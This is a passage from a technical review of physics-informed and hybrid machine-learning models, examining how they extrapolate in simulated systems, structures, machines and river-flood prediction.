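Bradley and Cross repeated the test with laboratory measurements from a vibrating wing on a simple metal model of an aircraft. The required coverage was 70%, 60% and 30% with sparse measurements, and 80%, 60% and 20% with denser ones. The agreement with the simulated surface is encouraging, but all these cases involve one regular oscillation. The only physical prior was that the motion repeats, and a structure whose frequency changed with damage or temperature would violate it.

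The periodic kernel also extends useful predictions only a limited distance from the data. Bradley and Cross multiplied it by an ordinary kernel that fades with distance, so their models return to a constant far from the data, like any other Gaussian process with a constant mean, and their predictions there are no longer based on physics.

### When the law is wrong

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan analysed a machine with friction by fitting a law that omitted friction and treating it as complete. The estimated efficiency was too low, and more observations mainly narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong value. In O'Hagan's figures, the estimate was about three standard deviations from the true efficiency with 11 observations and almost seven with 91.

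Extrapolation makes this worse. At an effort of 20, the machine does 6.5 units of work, but the fit to 11 observations predicts 11.2 and the fit to 91 predicts 11.4. Their standard deviations, which reflect only uncertainty in the efficiency, are 0.58 and 0.24, so the errors are about 8 and 20 standard deviations. The extra data from the familiar range reduced the model's uncertainty without making its prediction more accurate. Allowing for error in the law, as Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework does, would widen these intervals.

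#### A wrong solubility curve

A soft constraint gives the data a chance to correct a wrong law. Nai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Batch Crystallization Under Uncertainty Using Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, tested this on simulated batches of paracetamol, which crystallises as its solution cools. Their model was an LSTM trained to minimise

data error + λ × violation of the crystallisation equations.

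In one experiment, the solubility in those equations was off by 10% at every temperature. Solubility is the concentration at which crystals stop growing. Suppose the true solubility is 10, the equations use 11, and the current concentration is 12. Growth depends on the excess over solubility, which is 2 in reality but only 1 in the equations. A larger rate constant could make up for that difference, but it can't change the concentration at which growth stops. The real solution keeps losing material until its concentration reaches 10, while growth in the equations stops at 11.

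With 60 training batches, weights λ between 1 and 10 gave the best results, with a test error less than a tenth of that without any physics. Even with the wrong solubility, the equations contained useful information about how crystal number, size and concentration change together, and the penalty was weak enough for the data to correct the final concentration. With much larger weights, the error rose again because the penalty pulled the network's predictions away from the measurements and towards the wrong solubility. With ten batches or fewer, all the models performed about equally well.

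The test batches came from the same ranges of temperature, cooling rate and concentration as the training batches. The experiment therefore shows that slightly wrong physics can improve accuracy within those ranges, but it did not test accuracy under shift. The correction could easily disappear outside those ranges, because it came from measurements within them, while the penalty pulls predictions towards the wrong end point everywhere.

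The weight λ is also hard to choose. In a separate experiment with a correct solubility curve, Nai and colleagues gave the network measurements only from the start and end of each batch. Without physics, the network drew an arbitrary smooth curve between them. The best weight was 10,000, far above the range that worked with the wrong curve. At a weight of 10 billion, the trained network satisfied the equations trivially, with physical rates set so that almost nothing happened, much as the PINN for Allen–Cahn had settled on zero. A developer needs test cases to tune λ, and there are none for unprecedented conditions.

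#### Parameters that compensate for each other

A correct law can also become unreliable through its fitted parameters. In these simulations, crystal growth is proportional to

k e^(−E/RT),

where T is the temperature, R is the gas constant, and k and E are constants to be learned. With mild measurement noise and ten training batches, Nai and colleagues' model estimated k as about 2,100 instead of 273,000, and E as 28,750 joules per mole instead of 41,300. The predicted concentrations still followed the true ones closely, since the two errors largely cancel.

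The errors in the two fitted values cancel only over a limited range of temperatures. For the same excess concentration, the fitted pair gives a growth rate 17% above the true one at 300 kelvin and 43% below it at 350 kelvin. A hybrid model that used these values for a hotter process would make wrong predictions with the right equation, and the error would have been hard to detect from measurements of familiar batches.

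### Preventing the learned part from hiding a wrong law

The crystallisation network did well because it could depart from its equations, but the same freedom can hide errors in those equations. In *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, Kuang and Lin (2024) regard this as a fault and propose a hybrid model whose learned part cannot compensate for an incorrect physical law.

The example is a pendulum pushed by a varying torque. The law in the hybrid replaces the sine of the angle in the true equation with the angle itself, a standard approximation for small swings. With the constants used, the approximation predicts that a steady torque u holds the pendulum at u/4 radians. For a torque of 2 this gives 0.50, close to the true 0.52. For a torque of 10 it gives 2.5, but under the true equation gravity can balance a torque of at most 4, so the pendulum goes over the top and keeps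 turning.

Kuang and Lin restrict the learned part so that it cannot imitate the law. When the torque is a pure wave of frequency ω, the approximate law responds only at ω. The learned part starts from polynomials that turn such a wave into multiples of its frequency, for example

4cos³(ωt) − 3cos(ωt) = cos(3ωt).

It can therefore respond at 3ω, 5ω and so on, but never at ω. Over a long time, the product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero. In a least-squares fit, the best learned correction is therefore zero if the law is right. The best value of the law's damping is also the same with or without the correction, so the law and the correction cannot compensate for each other's errors, whereas physical parameters and a flexible discrepancy can.

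They then tested the hybrid on irregular torques. With moderate torques, the law alone had an error of 12.5% of the size of the true signal, and the hybrid reduced this to 6.3%. With strong torques, which sent the pendulum over the top, the law's error was 89% and the hybrid's was still 82%.

Kuang and Lin count the second result as a success. A more flexible network might have fitted the strong pushes well, and an engineer would then have had no reason to suspect the law. In their terms, the criterion guarantees that a hybrid is *not* robust to misinformation in its physics. The resulting model is useless for strong pushes, but the engineer can see during testing that the law may be wrong.

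The guarantee covers only pure waves of one chosen amplitude, so it did not apply to the irregular torques. The approach also needs a learned part designed for the particular law, which is much harder to do for a river or a power grid than for a linear equation. The signal appears only if the tests include conditions in which the law fails, and the hybrid would have looked good if it had been tested only on moderate pushes.

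### Learned parts that override the law

Even a law that describes part of a system correctly may contribute little if the learned part is flexible enough to replace it. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021) demonstrated this in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* with a simulated pendulum subject to friction and a varying push. Their model was an autoencoder, which compresses each recording into a few numbers and reconstructs the recording from them. One number was meant to be the pendulum's frequency, which went into the equation for a pendulum without friction or pushes, and neural networks added the effects this equation left out.

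| Model | Reconstruction error | Error in the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid, ordinary training | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid, restricted learned part | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The two hybrids reconstructed the recordings almost equally well, but with ordinary training the frequency was badly wrong and the networks compensated for the error. Reconstruction accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In a second system, where a substance spread out as it was carried along, the unrestricted hybrid had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the restricted one, but its error in the diffusion coefficient was 27 times larger. In Takeishi and Kalousis's example of predicting this system past the training period, only the restricted hybrid's predictions were adequate.

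Their restrictions penalise the difference between the full model and its physical part, and train the encoder to recover known parameters from recordings generated by the equation. This keeps the equation in use, but doesn't by itself protect the hybrid under shift. Wehenkel and colleagues tested the same restricted autoencoder on shifted reaction–diffusion data, and it failed about as badly as APHYNITY. They explain that the encoder was trained on new parameters only after another network had removed unmodelled effects from the recordings, and that this other network was trained only on data from the original range. Expert augmentation repaired this hybrid too.

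Koune and Cicirello (2025), in *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder*, found the same problem in a simulated beam that bends under a load. Their equation for the beam includes the load's position, but when the load moved, most of the change in the predicted shape came from the learned part of the model, which was supposed to account only for temperature and a damaged support. Under shift, such a model has to use a network to extrapolate an effect that its equation already describes.

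Training normally adjusts the encoder so that the numbers it passes to the learned part help to reconstruct the measurement. As a remedy, Koune and Cicirello reversed this training signal, so those numbers keep only information that also helps to predict temperature or damage. The equation then represented the effect of the load again. If the reversed signal is too strong, though, the encoder stops capturing anything useful.

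The reversed signal also widened the model's uncertainty bands in a simulated oscillator. The unrestricted learned part had fitted small random differences in starting position that neither the equation nor the additional measurements described, which could make the stated uncertainty too small. The model left more of these differences unexplained when the signal was reversed.

The hybrid that made proper use of the law did not extrapolate better than a good purely learned model. In a third test, models estimated the deterioration of simulated bridges from strain measurements. They were trained on a quarter of the possible combinations of support stiffness and tested on the rest. The restricted hybrid explained 81% of the variance, an unrestricted version 68%, an ordinary neural network 37% and a plain Gaussian process 82%. The difference between the restricted hybrid and the Gaussian process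 is far smaller than the variation between runs.

The hybrid's design may explain this. Its equation reconstructs the strains, but a separate network estimates the deterioration from the encoder's output. The equation influences that estimate only through training, so the hybrid has no physical prediction of deterioration to fall back on.

### Separating a bad law from a bad learned part

When the law was valid, the failures came from the learned part of the model or from its training. Encoders estimated the parameters of unfamiliar systems poorly, PINNs became inaccurate beyond their collocation points or converged to the wrong solution, and flexible networks fitted effects that the equation could have explained. The law itself caused the failures with the incomplete friction law, the wrong solubility and the pendulum going over the top, and following it more closely did not help.

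Some of these signs are also useful for real systems, where the true physics is unknown. If the error on measured data rises as a developer gives the equations more weight, the equations may be wrong, although poor training can look similar. If repeated training runs fit the data equally well but return very different physical parameters, the learned part or other parameters are probably compensating for the differences. Neither sign is reliable when the equations fail only outside the measured range.

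The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of failure can worsen the other. Expert augmentation repairs an encoder by generating new cases from the physical law, so errors in the law carry over into those cases. If an engineer used the small-swing approximation to prepare a hybrid for a steady torque of 10, the added examples would show a pendulum resting at 2.5 radians. Unless the learned term corrected this, the encoder would be retrained on physically impossible behavior.

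## Tests on structures, materials and machines

Nobody knows the exact law behind the measurements from a real structure or machine, so researchers test a model on measurements they withheld from training. Many studies withhold only measurements taken under conditions like those in the training data, which reveals little about how well the model extrapolates.

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of physics-informed models that detect faults in machines or predict when they will fail. The studies consistently report that these models are more accurate than purely learned ones, but most of their evidence on generalisation comes from conditions within the range of the training data. The review concludes that better performance outside that range "remains largely unsubstantiated".

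Braun and colleagues also found comparisons that were biased towards physics-informed models. Most studies compare an elaborate physics-informed model with a simple learned one, rather than with the same model without the physics, so the gain may come from a larger or better-tuned network. In one study, the researchers fitted two laws of metal fatigue to the whole dataset before they separated the test cases, so the physical part of the model was fitted partly to the test data.

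### Wave loads on an offshore tower

Many platforms in the North Sea are near or past the end of their design lives. To estimate how much longer they can stand, engineers need to know the force that waves exert on them. A common tool is Morison's equation, introduced in 1950:

F = C′d·U|U| + C′m·U̇

F is the force on each metre of a slender column, U is the water's velocity and U̇ is its acceleration. The first term is drag, which grows with the square of the speed. Writing U|U| instead of U² makes the drag change direction when the flow does. The second term is the force from the water's acceleration. The constants C′d and C′m combine the water's density, the column's width and two coefficients that engineers look up in handbooks or fit to measurements.

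For a column 0.48 metres wide in seawater, typical handbook coefficients give a C′d of about 148 and a C′m of about 223. Water moving at 1 metre per second and accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared exerts 148 + 111 = 259 newtons per metre. At 2 metres per second and the same acceleration, the force is about 702 newtons per metre.

The equation assumes that the column does not disturb the waves, that the waves have not broken and that the water moves along a single line. It also leaves out the vortices that form behind the column. Its error is typically about 20%.

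Pitchforth and colleagues corrected this equation with a Gaussian process and tested the combined model on measurements from the Christchurch Bay Tower, a structure built for research on waves and currents. Instruments on a column 0.48 metres wide recorded the water's motion and the horizontal force. They chose 3,000 consecutive readings from a period when the water moved mainly in one direction, and divided them into consecutive thirds for training, validation and testing. At 13.25 readings a second, each third lasted about 75 seconds.

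Pitchforth and colleagues' Gaussian process also takes the three previous forces as inputs. On a working platform nobody measures the force continuously, so the model has to use its own earlier predictions, and errors can build up. They therefore fed back random samples from each predicted distribution instead of only its mean, which made the model's intervals 75% wider on average. Neither Morison's equation nor the learned correction suited two moments when the force dropped suddenly, probably because the waves changed direction. The wider intervals still included the measured force at those moments, while the narrower ones did not.

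The researchers measured accuracy with a normalised squared error, on which 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than predicting the mean. The error was 19.5% for Morison's equation, 14.6% for the purely learned model and 13.8% for the residual model. The residual model's error was 29.13% lower than that of Morison's equation and 5.48% lower than that of the purely learned model.

The second improvement was 0.8 percentage points on 75 seconds of data. In a simpler version without the previous forces as inputs, the residual model was slightly worse than the purely learned one, at 16.8% against 16.4%. Adding physics helped little here because the test readings were mostly within the range of the training and validation data.

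#### Reducing the coverage

Pitchforth and colleagues made the models extrapolate by shortening the training and validation sets so that they covered less of the test conditions. To measure coverage, they plotted the water's velocity against its acceleration, drew boundaries around the readings, and calculated the share of the test area that also lay inside the training and validation boundaries. They lowered this share from 80% to zero. As it approached zero, the purely learned model's error rose steeply, while the residual model's rose much less.

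| Model with no data | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| Purely learned | 100% |
| Morison's output as an extra input | 100% |
| Residual model, handbook coefficients | 54.03% |
| Residual model, coefficients fitted beforehand | 21.26% |

With no data, the learned correction is zero and the residual model reduces to Morison's equation, so the last two figures are that equation's errors. The 100% is the error of predicting zero force. These real measurements confirm that Morison's equation is a much better fallback than a constant, but its error depends strongly on the coefficients, which gave 54% in one case and 21% in the other.

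The better coefficients came from the complete validation set, 1,000 readings taken within minutes of the test readings. The purely learned model had none of these readings at zero coverage. Pitchforth and colleagues meant this case to represent a company that already has a validated formula, and the comparison is reasonable for such a company. But it does not show how well the formula would work in a storm unlike the sea conditions used to calibrate it.

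Shortening the training set also removes examples from familiar conditions, so some of the rise in error may come from less data rather than from extrapolation. The study uses less than four minutes of measurements from one column, taken during a period that suited the equation's assumption about direction. It is good evidence that the return to physics works as designed, but weak evidence of how much it would help at other sites.

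The same group at the University of Sheffield later examined other structures, including the Tamar Bridge in south-west England. The bridge's deck moves as the temperature changes, and its cables lengthen in proportion to temperature, so a straight line can serve as the physical part of a residual model. Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *From Grey-Box to Green-Box* that, across several such examples, hybrids often needed less training data to reach a required accuracy. But they deliberately chose examples in which physics had already improved predictions, so their results cannot show how often it does.

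### Physical quantities as inputs

The model in the table that received the output of Morison's equation as an extra input used the same equation and coefficients as the residual model. In the ordinary test, its error was 14.1%, almost as low as the residual model's. With very little data, it was no better than the purely learned model.

The two models differ in where they use Morison's equation. Suppose the largest force the equation gives for the training readings is 100 newtons per metre, and it gives 300 for a bigger wave. The residual model adds its correction to 300. The other model takes 300 as one coordinate of its input, and if that input is far from every training example, the prediction returns to the prior mean, whatever force the equation gives.

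Physical inputs have worked better in a heat pump. *Physics-Informed Virtual Sensing for Isentropic Efficiency* uses neural networks to estimate the efficiency of the pump's compressor when one pressure or temperature sensor is missing. This efficiency is the ratio of the work an ideal compressor would need to the work the real one does. Engineers normally calculate it from the pressure and temperature on both sides of the compressor.

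The researchers trained networks on every feasible combination of two to four inputs, which were either raw sensor readings or thermodynamic quantities calculated from them, such as entropy. They then tested the networks on a region of operating conditions held out from training. The best combinations included the entropy of the refrigerant leaving the compressor, together with the pressure and boiling temperature on the inlet side. These combinations reduced the error in the held-out region by up to 70% compared with raw readings, but were modestly less accurate under conditions like those in training. Choosing the inputs mattered more than tuning the network.

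A calculated input can help because it may turn an unfamiliar combination of readings into a familiar value. The drag on a vehicle, for example, depends on air density times speed squared. Suppose a network has been trained on speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second in air of density 1.2, so that this product lies between 120 and 480. A speed of 25 in air of density 0.6 is outside the training range on both inputs, but the product is 375, which is well within its range. A network that receives only the product does not need to extrapolate. For the big wave at the tower, however, the output of Morison's equation was itself outside the training range.

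The 70% reduction is the largest among many combinations of inputs, so an engineer who chose the inputs beforehand should expect less. The result also comes from a single heat pump. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Robust Industrial Diagnostics* (Eftychis, Nowaczyk and Pashami), the plan for a doctoral thesis that began with this study, lists tests on pumps of other sizes and designs as future work. Those tests will be harder, because the same readings may relate differently to efficiency in a different pump.

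### Concrete under pressure

Concrete is stronger when squeezed from all sides, because the pressure keeps cracks from opening. Engineers measure this in triaxial compression tests, in which they hold a sample under pressure from the sides and press on its ends until it fails. In *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a Gaussian process on four such tests, at side pressures of 7, 14, 20 and 34 megapascals.

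Li and colleagues replaced only the failure surface of the established Karagozian & Case concrete (KCC) model with one learned from measured stress, strain and pressure. The failure surface is the stress that the concrete can carry at a given pressure and deformation. In the original model, it consists of fixed formulas with more than 38 parameters, and different analysts can arrive at quite different values for the same concrete.

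They then added two rules: strength must not fall as pressure rises, and it must rise to a peak and then decline as the sample is sheared. Neither is a hard constraint, because the training procedure checks the pressure rule at selected points, allowing a 2.5% probability of violation at each, and the peak rule applies only to the average curve from which the process starts.

The table gives normalised errors in percent for some of the pressures left out of training. The last column gives the errors for an unconstrained process that also learned from eight simulated tests.

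| Side pressure (MPa) | Unconstrained | Constrained | Unconstrained, with simulated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 28 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| 35 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 37 | 24.4 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| 39 | 52.0 | 12.0 | 9.4 |

Above 34 megapascals, the unconstrained process predicted that concrete weakens as the pressure rises, and its error grew to 52%. The constrained process's error rose slowly and reached only 12%, which is the gradual loss of accuracy that graceful degradation requires. The rules also helped at 28 megapascals, in the wide gap between two training pressures. But they set only the direction of a trend, not its size, and at 6 megapascals, below the training range, they made the prediction worse.

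All of these errors measure the distance from the KCC model, because Li and colleagues had no laboratory tests at the withheld pressures and used simulations from a calibrated version of the model as the true values. Earlier researchers had calibrated it with the same set of laboratory tests, and two members of Li's team work for the company the model is named after. The study therefore shows that, at 39 megapascals, the constrained process agrees better with the established model, whose fixed formulas the researchers consider too inflexible. Real concrete at that pressure might behave differently from both.

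The last column makes the process with extra data look better than it is, because the simulated tests used to train it came from the same model that supplied the true values.

#### Were the narrower intervals justified?

The constrained process also gave much narrower 95% intervals, which Li and colleagues count as an advantage. They do not report how many of the true values fall inside them, so the intervals could be too narrow.

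The way the pressure rule works gives some reason for doubt. The process predicts a slope, the change in strength per unit of pressure, with a standard deviation. The rule limits the probability of a negative slope to 2.5%, so the predicted slope must be at least 1.96 times its standard deviation. Suppose the predicted slope and its standard deviation are both 0.5, which leaves a 16% chance that the true slope is negative. Training can satisfy the rule by reducing the standard deviation to 0.255, without any new measurement or change in the predicted slope.

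Some narrowing of the interval is justified. If strength cannot fall as pressure rises, very low strengths at 39 megapascals are impossible, so the lower end should move up. But the rule sets no maximum strength, so it does not justify lowering the upper end.

Samples of the same concrete also differ from one another, but a single test at each pressure can't show by how much, and neither can a comparison with smooth simulated curves. An engineer setting a safety margin would need the intervals checked against repeated laboratory tests at the new pressures.

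The rule about the peak also has a known limit. Under very high pressure or extreme impact, the pores in concrete collapse and the material can harden again after its peak. The rule would then exclude the correct answer, so Li and colleagues restrict their model to moderate pressures.

### Printed sensors from different production runs

Printing sensors on a moving roll of film is cheap, but the manufacturer can't control the thickness of each layer precisely. *Physics-informed Machine Learning for Accelerated Testing of Roll-to-roll Printed Sensors*, by Mouli, Sedaghat and colleagues, studies printed sensors that measure nitrate in soil and water. Before use, each sensor has to soak in a nitrate solution for about 40 hours until its voltage settles. The researchers had measurements from around 300 electrodes and wanted to predict the later voltage from the first six hours of readings.

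The physical model describes a voltage that rises with the logarithm of time and then levels off. The final voltage depends on the thickness of the sensor's membrane, which differs between production runs. At room temperature, increasing the thickness from 55 to 155 thousandths of a millimetre raises the final voltage by about 53 millivolts. A purely learned model trained only on thin membranes has no examples of this increase.

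Mouli and colleagues compared this model with a purely learned network and two hybrids. One hybrid was APHYNITY, whose encoder had failed on unfamiliar pendulums and chemical reactions in simulated tests by Wehenkel and colleagues. The other, PhysicsDNA, has no encoder and fits the physical parameters directly to the first six hours of readings from each new sensor. Its correction network also receives those readings. The table gives typical errors in millivolts, for voltages up to about 200 mV.

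| Model | Sensors made like those in training | Sensors made differently | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely learned | 15.7 | 134.8 | 8.6 |
| Physical model alone | 42.1 | 110.9 | 2.6 |
| APHYNITY | 40.8 | 108.6 | 2.7 |
| PhysicsDNA | 15.1 | 62.3 | 4.1 |

PhysicsDNA matched the purely learned network on familiar sensors and had less than half its error on unfamiliar ones. APHYNITY, the next best method, had about 1.7 times the error of PhysicsDNA. The physical model lost the least accuracy in relative terms, but only because it was already inaccurate on familiar sensors. An error of 62 millivolts is still too large for a test meant to replace the full soaking period, and Mouli and colleagues say that none of the methods extrapolated perfectly.

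APHYNITY was a weak baseline on the real data. Its correction network received only the first voltage, which was zero for every sensor, so it could not distinguish between sensors. PhysicsDNA changed both the network's input and the method of estimating the physical parameters, but the study does not test the two changes separately. Some of the gain could therefore come from the more informative input rather than the physics. The comparison also reports only one error for each method, without showing how much it varies between training runs.

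In simulated data where only the thickness changed, APHYNITY, a hybrid with a valid equation, had an error of 32.8 millivolts, almost three times the purely learned network's 11.9. The physical model's error was 16.0 millivolts and PhysicsDNA's was 6.7. Mouli and colleagues point to the same weakness in the encoder that Wehenkel and colleagues found.

Fitting the parameters to each new sensor avoids that problem, but only because the factory already has six hours of measurements from it.

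### Ship engines and corrections that do not fade

The engine power a ship needs grows roughly with the cube of its speed. Shipbuilders measure this relation for each new ship during sea trials in calm water. Bourchas and Papalambrou (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, used the trial curves as the physical part of a residual model. The learned part predicts the extra power due to wind, loading and other conditions at sea. They tried boosted decision trees, an ordinary neural network and a PINN for the learned part, and compared each hybrid with the same type of model trained without the trial curves.

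The data were about 40,000 records from five months of one ship's operation. On test records, all three hybrids were less accurate than their counterparts trained only on data.

| Learned part | Error without trial curves (kW) | Error with trial curves (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 195 | 208 |
| Neural network | 225 | 284 |
| PINN | 212 | 229 |

The researchers assigned records to training and testing at random, so a test record could come from a few minutes after a training record. This table therefore measures ordinary accuracy, not extrapolation.

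To test extrapolation, Bourchas and Papalambrou plotted each model's predicted power at speeds from 8 to 17 knots. Where the data lacked fast voyages, the predictions of decision trees used alone levelled off or even fell at higher speeds, while the hybrids' predictions kept rising smoothly. If power follows the cube of speed, going from 15 to 17 knots takes 46% more power, so a flat prediction over that range is badly wrong.

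A smooth rise is more plausible, but the hybrid produces one by design, because the trees' correction is constant beyond the data and the hybrid therefore follows the shape of the trial curve there. Its predictions could still be too high or too low, for instance if growth on the hull adds more resistance at high speed than at low speed. The researchers could have checked this by withholding every record above some speed and comparing the errors on those records, but they report no such test.

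A hybrid model did less well in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), which did measure the errors. The study compares a physical model, a linear model, an LSTM and a hybrid that adds a learned residual to the physical model. When temperatures went beyond the training range, the physical model's average error stayed about the same, but the errors of the other three grew. The hybrid still beat the LSTM in some cases.

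The researchers interpret the physical model's steady error as rigidity. But if this hybrid had reverted to its physical model outside the training range, its error there would have been just as steady. The learned correction evidently stayed active and made the predictions worse than they were within the training range.

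## River-flow models tested on floods and warmer climates

Hydrologists have decades of daily rainfall and flow records for hundreds of rivers, so they can compare purely learned, physical and hybrid models over a much wider range of conditions than one offshore column or one ship provides. They can also control how the test conditions differ from the training data by choosing which years to withhold.

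In most comparisons below, the purely learned model is an LSTM, the physical model is HBV, and the hybrid uses an LSTM to set HBV's parameters.

### One network and sixteen bucket models

HBV keeps track of the water stored as snow, in the soil and underground. When rain reaches the soil, some of it stays there and the rest passes on to the buckets that feed the river. In the standard formula, the share that passes on is

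(S/S_max)^β,

where S is the water already in the soil, S_max is the most the soil can hold, and β is a parameter. If the soil is half full, a β of 1 passes on 50% of the rain and a β of 3 passes on 12.5%. The lower buckets then release water in proportion to their contents.

The hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV in parallel, which lets it represent differences within a catchment. As Acuña Espinoza and colleagues describe, each copy has 13 parameters, and two more control how the water spreads out in time on its way to the gauge, so the LSTM must supply 16 × 13 + 2 = 210 numbers. Two of the 13 parameters, β and one that governs evaporation, can change daily, while the other 11 stay fixed. The hybrid averages the flows from the 16 copies and routes the result to the gauge. Training compares this flow with the measured one and adjusts the LSTM's weights.

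The LSTM in this design outputs HBV's parameters rather than the flow, so the ceiling that any LSTM has on its outputs applies to those parameters. More rain still adds water to the buckets, and because HBV conserves mass, that water has to evaporate, stay in storage or reach the river.

### Withheld floods and a mass-conserving LSTM

Many hydrologists expected purely learned models to fail on floods larger than any in their training data. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this on 498 river basins in the United States in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. For each basin, they estimated the size of flood that occurs on average once in five years. They trained an LSTM only on years whose largest flood was smaller than that, then tested it on years with a larger one.

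They compared it with two physical models. The Sacramento model is a bucket model, which they calibrated on the same years as the LSTM. The US National Water Model describes the land surface and river channels in more detail. Its operators had calibrated it on an ordinary run of years, with large floods left in, which gave it a slight advantage.

Over the withheld years as a whole, the LSTM was more accurate than both physical models. Baste and colleagues are more cautious about the most extreme floods, where they report that the LSTM beat one physical model and was slightly worse than the other. The LSTM's accuracy did not collapse in either case, and the physical models had no general advantage outside the training range.

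Frame and colleagues also tested an LSTM that has to conserve mass. The numbers in an ordinary LSTM's memory have no physical meaning, but in this version they represent amounts of stored water. Rain adds to these stores, and every millimetre must then stay there, leave as river flow, or move to separate stores that represent losses such as evaporation. This hard constraint made the predictions for the withheld years worse, although its advocates expected it to help most in such conditions. The loss of accuracy was moderate, since the constrained network still beat both physical models over those years.

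#### Why a true law can reduce accuracy

Conservation of mass applies to the rain that actually falls on any catchment, but a model receives only the measured rain. Suppose a catchment gets 100 millimetres of rain, of which 10 evaporate and 90 reach the river, but the gauges record only 80. A mass-conserving model cannot predict 90 unless it takes the other 10 from storage, which leaves too little water for later. An ordinary LSTM does not have to conserve mass, so it can learn that rivers in places like this carry more water than the recorded rain would allow.

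The hydrologist Keith Beven had suggested that this freedom might explain why learned models outperform physical ones. In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with two rainfall datasets for the same US basins. The datasets give different long-term rainfall totals, so at least one must be wrong. The researchers trained an LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM, and calibrated the Sacramento model, on each dataset.

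The results support part of Beven's idea. Enforcing conservation appeared to reduce overall accuracy, and the ordinary LSTM learned to compensate for errors in the rainfall data that varied by place and time. But the constraint accounted for only a small part of the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model. Most of the physical model's disadvantage must therefore come from something else, such as equations too simple for the catchments they describe.

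### Rare floods in 531 US basins

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues ran a test similar to the 2022 study by Frame and colleagues, on 531 US basins, and added a hybrid that uses HBV. They used 9,489 years of records for training and 3,429 for testing, and left a one-year gap between the training and test periods so that no test weather entered the training data. They trained the LSTM and the hybrid each on all the basins together, but calibrated HBV separately for each basin.

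Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. These scores include every day of the test years, and most of those days were unremarkable. To examine floods, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues picked out 17,580 flow peaks and grouped them by rarity.

For floods with return periods of up to 25 years, the LSTM had slightly smaller errors than the other two models. For rarer floods, the gap between the LSTM and the hybrid was within the variation between training runs. Across the repeated runs and the three rarest flood groups, the hybrid had the lower median error in seven comparisons, the LSTM had it in three, and they tied in four.

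#### Where the ceiling mattered

The LSTM in this test could not predict more than 83.9 millimetres a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9. It would therefore underestimate a flood of 100 millimetres a day by at least 16%, and one of 200 millimetres by at least 58%.

Floods of that size are rare, and most of the 531 basins never had one. The ceiling mattered mainly in a group of very wet basins in the Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better on floods expected less than once a century. Of the ten basins in this group with the largest errors, seven had floods above the LSTM's ceiling. An average over all 531 basins hides this difference, but an engineer working in one of those seven would choose a model based on it.

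The test also made the problem look worse than it is, because withholding large floods from training lowers the highest flow the model can predict. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that nobody would discard the largest recorded floods when preparing a model for real use.

#### Why the hybrid also predicted too little

The hybrid and HBV have no ceiling, but they also underestimated the largest floods. In two of the most extreme cases, at least as much rain fell as the river carried away, so the models had enough water but released it too slowly.

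HBV has no fast route from rain to river, because all the water has to pass through at least one bucket. A bucket that releases 30% of its contents each day turns a sudden 100 millimetres of rain into 30 on the first day, 21 on the second and 15 on the third. If the rain actually runs off the surface within a day, the model conserves mass but still misses most of the peak.

Floods in dry regions often come from intense rain that runs straight off the ground. In the arid basins of the central United States, the LSTM tended to be more accurate than the hybrid, which Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute to the hybrid's lack of a fast route for this water. The hybrid's LSTM can partly compensate by changing β from day to day, but during intense storms β reached the limit of its permitted range. A wider range or an extra channel for surface runoff might help, but the researchers did not test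 either.

In two other extreme floods, both in Oregon, the river carried more water than the recorded rain had supplied. The gauges may have missed some of the rain, or melting snow may have added water that HBV's snow equations did not release. In either case, a model that conserves mass had too little water to reproduce the flood.

The three models therefore had similar errors for different reasons. The LSTM reached a limit set by its architecture, while the hybrid and HBV had equations that responded too slowly or received too little water as input. A better rain gauge network would help with the Oregon floods but would not raise the LSTM's limit.

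### Design storms and measured ceilings

Baste and colleagues kept every recorded flood in the Swiss training data and tested on synthetic design storms, which avoided the artificial shortage of large floods. Even so, flows on 66 days in the training data exceeded the LSTM's ceiling of 73 millimetres a day.

Those 66 days made up about 0.01% of the training data. The network was trained on each of them 20 times, but training minimises an average error, and fitting a handful of extreme days does little to reduce that average if it makes ordinary days worse. Extreme floods may also need a different relation between rain and flow. Baste and colleagues could not determine which of these causes was the most important. Their result shows that an LSTM can fail to reproduce large floods even when its training data include them.

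#### A falling share of runoff

Hydrologists expect the runoff coefficient, the fraction of a storm's rain that ends up in the river, to rise in larger storms. In the three Swiss one-day storms with the most runoff, the LSTM's peak flow per millimetre of rain fell by about 24% between the 50-year and the 300-year versions, while the hybrid's rose by about 9%. Baste and colleagues also looked at the storm with the most runoff in each of their 25 test catchments. In these storms, rain grew by 43% on average, the LSTM's flow by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%. The two models differed less in this wider sample, but the LSTM's flow still grew less than the rain, contrary to what hydrologists expect.

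The problem was also less severe in longer storms, because the rain on any single day was less extreme. The two models' predictions were much closer together when the rain fell over three days, and closer still over five. In catchments that produce little runoff, the LSTM often predicted more flow than the hybrid, and its predictions showed no obvious flattening. An LSTM's predictions can therefore be reasonable in most catchments but fail in the few with the most severe floods.

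#### Attempts to raise the ceiling

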